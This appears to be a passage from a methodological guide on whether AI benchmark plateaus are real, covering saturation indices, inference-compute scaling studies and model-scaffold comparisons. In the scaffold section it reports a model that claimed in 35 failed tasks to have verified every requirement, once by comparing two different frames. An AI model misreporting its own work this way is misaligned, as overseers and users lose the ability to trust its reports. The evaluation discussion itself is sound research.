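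### Measuring whether the leaders are tied

The top scores may also be close together because the test is too short to separate them. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n), which is the typical error from having drawn those questions and not others. For a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 questions and 1 point with 2,500. RiemannBench, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has only 25. Mythos 5 scored 55% on it and Mythos Preview 43%, but the standard error of that 12-point difference is about 14 points.

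*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an index. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score, and stagnant if they are indistinguishable but well below it. The calculation uses the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅.

1. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller effective number, n_eff = n^0.5.
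2. Compute the standard error of the difference: SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff).
3. Divide the gap by it: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. The index is exp(−R²).

An exact tie gives an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. The method treats the best score any model has reached as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. A high index can therefore mean either saturation or stagnation. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, and its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, so it is saturated. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, but its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues class it as stagnant. To distinguish the two, an evaluator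 needs separate evidence about the ceiling, such as an audit of the questions that models keep failing.

### What 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which developers had used in their own model reports. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin. The index was high for 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was 0.9 or more. Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about what made it high.

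| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | True of the raw figures, but the multilingual tests were 16 months younger on average |
| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Some support: expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age |
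| Multiple-choice tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | Older tests were somewhat more saturated; popularity had no clear effect once age was allowed for |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

Age has less effect than one might expect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built into the method, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index.

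Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on a private test set to keep a benchmark useful. Their advice is reasonable because scores on a private test can still reach an ordinary ceiling, and developers can still train for a known style of question. But the study included only four private benchmarks, so it could have missed a substantial benefit.

### A verdict that depends on one assumption

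Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth best scores 90%. The effective number of questions is √2,500 = 50. The standard error of the difference is √((0.93 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.10)/50) = 0.056, so R is 0.03/0.056 = 0.54. The index is then exp(−0.29), or about 0.75, which means the benchmark counts as highly saturated.

Now suppose the scores are 32% and 29%. The gap is the same, but the standard error is larger because scores nearer 50% vary more by chance. The index rises to about 0.90, but the best model still fails two-thirds of the questions, so this is stagnation rather than a solved test.

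Both verdicts reverse if the calculation uses all 2,500 questions.

| Best and fifth-best scores | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% and 90% | 50 | 5.6 points | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 93% and 90% | 2,500 | 0.8 points | 3.8 | less than 0.000001 |
| 32% and 29% | 50 | 9.2 points | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 32% and 29% | 2,500 | 1.3 points | 2.3 | 0.005 |

With the full count, a 3-point gap in the first case is nearly four standard errors, so the test clearly separates the models. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would hardly ever look saturated. A reduced count also partly allows for errors that the simple formula ignores, such as errors from related questions or from leaderboards that test models under different conditions. But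 the exponent of 0.5 is a compromise, not a measurement of that noise. When they switched to the full n, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category, out of the study's five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

An evaluator can calculate the index with both the reduced and the full task count and check whether the conclusions agree. In March 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 81% and the spread was 1.3 points. The index was 0.99 with the reduced count and about 0.77 with all 500 tasks, so the leaders were tied either way. If the conclusions differ, the evaluator should measure the noise directly by rerunning the models and comparing their answers question by question. This usually gives a smaller error than the formula, which treats the models' scores as independent even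 though all the models face the same questions.

### Replace, enlarge or go on

If the leaders are tied near the real ceiling of a sound test, they have mastered what it measures, and the evaluator needs a harder one. The evaluator also has to run older models on the new test, or there will be no trend. On a good replacement, scores are low but already spread out. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks written by the maintainers of the software involved, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 29.3%, its Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%.

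The kind of task affects how much room a test has left. Zhang and colleagues estimated that models with 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, can now score at most about 94% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

Replacement tests can saturate quickly too. After models saturated AIME, Anthropic moved to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. On the March 2026 problems, Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% and Mythos Preview scored 97.6%. By June, Mythos 5 had reached 99.8%.

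Replacement tests can also have the same faults as the tests they replace. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on that test was already climbing, and it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In one task described by The Decoder, the instructions call for one space but the hidden test expects two. The best score was still above 70%, partly because some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete repairs pass. Subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% therefore gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. It is safer to remove the faulty questions and score every model again on the rest.

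If the test is too short, the evaluator should add questions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many. Running the same questions repeatedly averages out random variation between a model's attempts, but it does not make a small set of questions more representative.

If the leading models are tied on a sound and sufficiently large test with plenty of room left, the plateau needs another explanation, and the evaluator should vary the inputs, starting with the token budget. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a stagnant benchmark can begin to separate models again when methods change, such as when developers introduce models that reason at length or use tools, which is a reason not to retire a benchmark too early. In March 2026, someone who trusted the audited ceiling of 83.6% would have concluded that SWE-bench Verified could not measure further progress, but within weeks one model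 scored 13 points higher than its predecessor.

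## Second check: does the score rise with more inference-time compute?

Scores on a benchmark can stay flat below its ceiling if its rules stop every model before it finishes working. An evaluator can check for this by running the same models on the same tasks with more inference-time compute.

### From repeated sampling to o1

The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to have the model attempt each problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

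Coverage often rose in nearly a straight line when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the number by ten. To see how such a line can arise, suppose a test has four equal groups of problems, and a model's success rates per attempt on them are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If the success rate on a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the average of this chance over the four groups.

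| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts brings another group of problems within reach and adds 16 to 25 points. Going from 43% to 68% takes 900 more attempts per problem, and going from 68% to 91% takes 9,000 more. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out, a straight line on a logarithmic axis looks like steady progress even though the compute required is growing exponentially.

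Extra attempts help only if the user can pick out a correct one. Software tests and proof checkers can do this automatically, but math word problems have no such checker. For those, Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote and with models trained to score them. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of the MATH benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selection method that improved more rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Extra attempts also don't help when a model lacks the required ability. The Pythia models, which may have seen too little code in training, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

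A model can use inference-time compute in parallel, on independent attempts, or serially, on one attempt where later steps can build on earlier ones. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied both on MATH with versions of Google's PaLM 2. Revising one answer tended to suit easier problems, where the first try was usually on the right track. Harder problems were more likely to need separate attempts, or a search in which another model scored each step. By choosing the method by difficulty, they matched plain repeated sampling with about a quarter of the compute. On the hardest problems, extra inference-time compute helped very little, and more pretraining worked better.

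The better method also depends on whether the user needs to save tokens or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that using compute serially took fewer tokens on a mathematics benchmark, but a vote among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

OpenAI used RL to train o1 to reason in a long chain of thought, which made serial inference-time compute part of the model itself. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 2024) includes a chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rising with thinking time, plotted on a logarithmic axis. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74% on the 2024 contest. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The same 64-way vote raised the older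 GPT-4o from 9% to 13%, a gain of 4 points compared with o1's 9.

OpenAI's next model, o3, seemed much better than o1 at ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. Its top score was 88%, compared with 32% for o1. Forethought estimates that o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute to get that score as o1 used in its low-compute setting. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 specifically for ARC-AGI, and no published results compared the two models at equal spending, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the jump came from a better model.

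### How the UK AI Security Institute compared generations

McFadyen and colleagues tested successive generations of models over the same range of budgets, covering 12 models and seven benchmarks in all. In the main experiment, six models worked on five benchmarks with the same instructions, tools and budgets. Three were successive releases from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The other two benchmarks test cyberattack skills, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already collected the data. Ten models attempted the first, a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in which the model has to find a hidden string by defeating a security measure. Five attempted the second, the simulated network attack The Last Ones.

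The study used three simple ways to let models work for longer.

- **Larger budgets.** The cap per run was 5 million to 30 million tokens in the main experiment, 50 million for capture-the-flag and 100 million for The Last Ones.
- **Context compaction.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In the main experiment, whenever a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model's own summary replaced the earlier part.
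- **Resubmission.** In the main experiment a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, correcting a mistake or trying a new approach. If it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, the run ended.

In the main experiment, each model had ten runs at every task. In five runs, the feedback after each submission confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other five, it showed whether the answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback showed the points earned instead. On the cyber tasks, models were always notified when they succeeded.

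The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so one long run also gives a result for every smaller budget. Averaging these results over many runs gives an inference-scaling curve. The table shows how far the curves rose beyond the largest budget that evaluators usually allow. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

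| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
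| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the error ranges are almost as wide as the gains, so the averages are a poor guide to how much any one model would gain.

The figure for TerminalBench is small because the test added only 37% to an already large budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain on TerminalBench was almost as large as the gain on FrontierMath. The large starting budget also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. That gain covers the whole range from 1 million to 10 million tokens, most of which the usual budgets already include.

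### The slope at the cap

No evaluator can raise the budget forever, so there has to be a rule for deciding when a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from a doubling by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, converts it into points per tenfold increase. If a model solves 59% of the tasks at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The study counts a slope below 1 point as a local plateau. This model's slope is far above that, so its 62% is a lower bound on what it can do.

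On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On the other three benchmarks in the main experiment, results varied by model and sometimes by whether the model received feedback.

In samples this small, one or two successes can push a model over the 1-point threshold, which corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two runs that succeed in the second half of the budget add 0.4 points, enough to cross it. On FrontierMath, with 12 problems, a single late success adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5. Chance may therefore explain why, on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. The number of late successes should be reported next to the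 slope, because a slope that depends on one or two of them doesn't establish whether the score rises with more compute.

You can also infer little from a slope near zero about budgets far beyond the cap. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, the curve for complete attacks would have been flat at zero. Partial credit reduces this problem. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and a shorter one against an industrial control system. It found that performance rose with the logarithm of compute and did not plateau.

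### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can have a higher curve than an older one because of its reach, efficiency or reliability, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs, a rule that screens out single lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for tasks within its reach. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed.

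For each benchmark, they fitted a regression on the model's release date and the task's difficulty. The table gives each regression's estimate of the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | −75% | +22 |
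| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach grew on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while the number of tokens fell on four. On the top three benchmarks in the table, reach grew mostly on the harder tasks. AISI also reports losses that the averages don't show, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

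Newer models' ability to solve harder tasks shows up mainly at large token budgets, because harder tasks usually take longer. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that this number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that only newer models can solve.

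Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose an older model makes an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of its steps and a newer one in 0.5%. On a 10-step task they succeed 90% and 95% of the time, a difference that a short test could easily miss. On a 100-step task they succeed 37% and 61% of the time.

AISI saw these effects in its own cyber tests before the larger study. With the security company Irregular, it gave models from before and during November 2025 budgets of up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the older models gained less from the larger budgets, and the newer ones made use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

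The token budget can even change how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which here means how long a human would need for the cyber tasks that the model completes with 80% probability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. It also made the trend across the past year's leading models about 60% steeper. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, though AISI notes that the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours.

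A low token cap can be useful when a test is close to saturation. METR (2026) cites AISI's experience that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The cap gives scores some room to rise, but the test then measures what a model can do within a limited token budget.

Newer models make better use of extra tokens on only some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how many points a model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. This rate rose clearly with release date on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly rose on the other three benchmarks they compared.

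*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is more sceptical. It groups benchmark results by half-year of release and finds diminishing returns in every period and no consistent trend in the gain per token, although scores rose and the budget at which they peaked generally grew. Its charts compare different models that used different numbers of tokens, so they are weaker evidence of how any one model responds to more tokens. They also rely heavily on question-and-answer tests. McFadyen and colleagues also found almost no generational change in the rate on Humanity's Last Exam, which both analyses include.

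### When a flat curve is not a limit

A larger budget has no effect on runs that end before using it. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer, and 8% used the full budget of 30 million tokens. The flat curve therefore shows only that the models ran out of new answers under this set-up. On TerminalBench, where scores kept rising, 34% of runs without feedback used the full budget.

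Turn caps and timeouts can also end a run early, and readers often cannot check for them. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit. Their own study cut off any tool call after three minutes and gave each FrontierMath program 30 seconds to produce its answer, which could rule out some solutions that need heavy computation. It also used only one scaffold. A better one might raise a flat curve, a possibility covered in the third check.

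The score also depends on how the token budget is split. When the researchers divided the same total budget among ten separate runs instead of spending it on one long run, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was smaller on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro (3 points each) and TerminalBench (6 points), where each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models benefited less, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

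Scores on very long runs can flatten because of the way an agent works. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. These problems have no perfect score and use different units, so the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

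Independent attempts give a baseline on this scale. If n attempts compete with m others of the same quality, each of the n + m is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best is one of the n are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points. The agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, then less, so beyond some length, starting afresh helped more than continuing. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than a single long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

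Higher scores were still possible on these problems. On programming-contest tasks where the agents levelled off within a day, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. The agents' curve had flattened because of how they used a long session, and an evaluator who ran only long sessions would have mistaken that plateau for the most the models could do.

Some plateaus do look like real limits. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents trying to improve other language models by post-training them. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents spent extra tokens refining their initial strategy, even when the task called for a different one. More tokens in the same session are unlikely to fix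 that, though separate sessions might start with different strategies.

### When a rising curve flatters the model

Telling a model whether its answer is right can make the curve steeper than users would see. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised the first-answer score by 25.2 points when models received feedback and by 9.3 when they did not. A user who doesn't know the answer cannot give that feedback. It is more realistic for software that comes with tests or for proofs that a computer can check.

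Even the scores from runs without feedback are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. A curve of best answers shows what a model can produce, which may be better than the answer it would submit.

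Grading errors can add to the effect. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, graded both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Two stronger models rechecked a sample of its Humanity's Last Exam decisions and found it had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, too few to explain the gains there. Its HealthBench grades were much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.24 around the stronger models' verdicts on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they go both ways. That is true of an average, but taking the best of ten attempts favours those the grader scored too high. Splitting the HealthBench budget among ten runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, and some of that gain may come from grading errors.

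Reading the whole curve from one long run can also exaggerate the rise. METR points out that people plan differently for a day's work and a week's, so a long run stopped early differs from a run planned for a small budget. A model with 10 million tokens may use the first million to explore, and its score at that point would understate what it could do with a total budget of 1 million. METR does not know how large this effect is in practice.

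Evaluators should also plot the tokens or money a model actually used, because a setting labelled "high effort" may not cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a newer version of the puzzle benchmark, made up of unfamiliar games. In one series of runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, which cost $26,098 in total, and 38.6% at medium effort, which cost $48,090.

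### How to run the check

The following protocol puts these precautions together.

1. Choose at least three generations of models, preferably from more than one developer. Give them all the same tasks, instructions, tools and feedback.
2. Use the same budgets for every model and space them evenly on a logarithmic scale, for instance 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. One of them should be the budget behind the headline metric.
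3. Run each task at least five times. If users would have no way to check answers, leave out the feedback and score the answer that the model finally gives.
4. On a sample of tasks, make separate runs at the smaller budgets and tell the model its limit. If these score higher than the early part of the long runs, use separate runs throughout.
5. Record why each run ended. If turn limits, timeouts or repeated answers stopped most of them, change the set-up before reading anything into a flat curve.
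6. Split the largest budget among several shorter runs, and see whether that beats one long run.
7. Calculate each model's slope at the cap and count the late successes behind it. Raise the cap as long as more tokens keep bringing new tasks within reach. AISI is developing a similar rule to set what it calls "minimum informative budgets".

The cost is manageable for a single suite. AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Running three models five times on each of 71 tasks takes 1,065 runs, or about $11,000 at the average price. Newer models may cost more per token, and a later check covers the price of a score.

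The evaluator then compares the model generations at each budget. If the newer models lead only at larger budgets, as with the invented models A to D, that is a sign of rerouted progress, whereas equal gains for every generation are not. If the runs used their tokens, splitting the budget did not help, and the curves are still flat for every generation, inference-time compute is probably not what limits the score, and the evaluator should check the tools and the scaffold next.

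## Third check: is the gain in the model or in its tools and scaffold?

McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold in their main experiment, and AISI says that a simple scaffold artificially limits the results of its own cyber tests. So the next step is to vary the scaffold as well as the model.

### What a scaffold adds

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, divides a scaffold into three procedures. The first selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees at each turn, the second carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and the third ends the run.

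The table shows what the parts of a scaffold do when an agent has to repair a bug in a program.

| Part | What it does during the repair | What a bare model can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Opens the files that the model asks for and returns their contents | Work from what is in the prompt |
| Code execution | Runs the edited program and returns its output or error message | Predict what the program would do |
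| Memory | Keeps notes and summaries when the full history no longer fits in the context | Use only what fits in the context |
| Retries | Returns a failed command as an error so that the model can try again | Correct itself before it answers |
| Checking | Runs tests, or has another model review the repair | Reread its own reasoning |
| Teams | Gives parts of the work to several agents and combines the results | Do the parts one after another |

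A bare-model test, in which the model reads a question and writes one answer, leaves out all six. The model can still reason at length, but it gets no new information from outside.

Small details of a scaffold can decide whether a run succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the model Kimi K3 on the same image-editing task, each in a different scaffold. In both runs, the model's script lacked the final quit command, so the editing program hung. One scaffold, openJiuwen, stops any command after 300 seconds and reports a timeout. The model then worked out the cause and finished the task in 11 minutes, partly by luck, because the hung program had already saved the image. The other, PI, has no default time limit, so the command never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image.

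Checking helps most when it brings in new information. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that used tools to verify their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, though this is only a correlation. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them the model wrote a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. One task was to design a game-console chip whose video output had to match a reference pixel by pixel. The model reached a perfect match by comparing two different frames. When the scaffold prompted it to check again, it repeated the comparison.

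### Four scores instead of two

When a new model comes out together with a new scaffold, an evaluator has to test both the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds to separate their effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the minimal valid design. The tasks and their order, the computing environment, the scoring and the stopping rules must be the same in all four tests. The scores below are invented.

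| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| New model | 47 | 70 | 23 |
| Gain from the new model | 7 | 18 | |

The score rises by 30 points from the old pair to the new pair. The new model alone adds 7 points and the new scaffold alone adds 12, which leaves 11:

interaction = 70 − 52 − 47 + 40 = 11

These 11 points depend on both the new model and the new scaffold, perhaps because the new model is better at interpreting test results and only the new scaffold runs tests.

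Evaluators often keep an old scaffold so that scores stay comparable over the years. They would then publish only the left-hand column, where the score rises from 40 to 47, and miss 23 of the 30 points gained. If the next model added only one more point in that column, the metric would appear to have plateaued. A developer that credits its new model with the whole rise from 40 to 70, on the other hand, overstates the model's contribution.

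The interaction is harder to measure than any single score because it combines the errors of all four. With 100 separately drawn tasks in each cell, its standard error is about 10 points, so the 11-point interaction could be chance. Using the same tasks in every cell usually reduces the error, and repeated runs reduce it further. Calculating the interaction in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is also sensible because a point is harder to gain near the top of a scale. In this example, the interaction is 0.48 out of a total gain of 1.25, nearly the same share as 11 out of 30 points.

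Zhang and colleagues tested a larger grid of three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each score is the average of two runs.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal scaffold had no retries, checks or compression of long histories. The improved one added retries and compression, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier saved state. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

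Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their view that the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. But they chose three models that were nearly tied on a public leaderboard and included one deliberately bare scaffold, which makes such a result likely. They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those swaps depend on a half-point gap, which is one success in 200 attempts.

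### Expressing a scaffold's effect as training compute

A 12-point gain from a technique on one test is hard to compare with a 5-point gain on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

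1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results from 2020 to 2023. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. The tools did not significantly improve translation. With an agent scaffold called LATS, GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on a programming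 test, a gain of more than 10. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5.

When no model matched the improved score, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A method of checking mathematical reasoning step by step added 8 points, and 200 times the compute had added 20, so the method's gain was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

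The invented grid shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the new model differs from the old one only in having ten times the training compute, which adds 7 points in the old scaffold. The new scaffold adds 12 points to the old model's score, equivalent to 10^(12/7), or about 50 times the compute. It adds 23 points to the new model's score, equivalent to about 1,900 times the compute. The two estimates for the same scaffold are far apart, and the second assumes that the straight line continues far beyond the data. Davidson and colleagues had the same problem with one mathematics benchmark, where the formula produced a gain of 1.2 million, and they thought some of these estimates implausible.

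Compute-equivalent gain also fails when a bare model cannot do the task at all. No amount of training compute would let a model browse the web without a browser, for example. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agent scaffolds for this reason. The measure is useful as a rough indication that changes made after training, which took little compute, once matched large increases in training compute, but it can't replace the four scores.

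### What scaffold comparisons have found

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares models and scaffolds on nine benchmarks. In its first 21,730 runs, a scaffold designed for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on repairing software. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with one browser scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

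A large scaffold effect does not always change the comparison between models. Zhang and colleagues quote results for two models, each run in two scaffolds, on the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The specialised scaffold added 34 points to both, so Claude led by 22 points in either scaffold and the interaction between model and scaffold was zero.

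Li and colleagues used newer models and harder tasks, and found a large interaction between model and scaffold. They tested five models in four configurable scaffolds on three benchmarks. These are the results for two of the models on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% | Claude by 8 points |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% | GPT by 13 |
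| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% | GPT by 17 |
| PI | 30% | 60% | GPT by 30 |

Each model attempted each task once, so the standard error of a difference is about 9 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks and could be chance. The change from an 8-point lead to a 30-point deficit is about three standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues did not fully match tools and thinking budgets across the scaffolds, so the comparison does not show which component caused the change.

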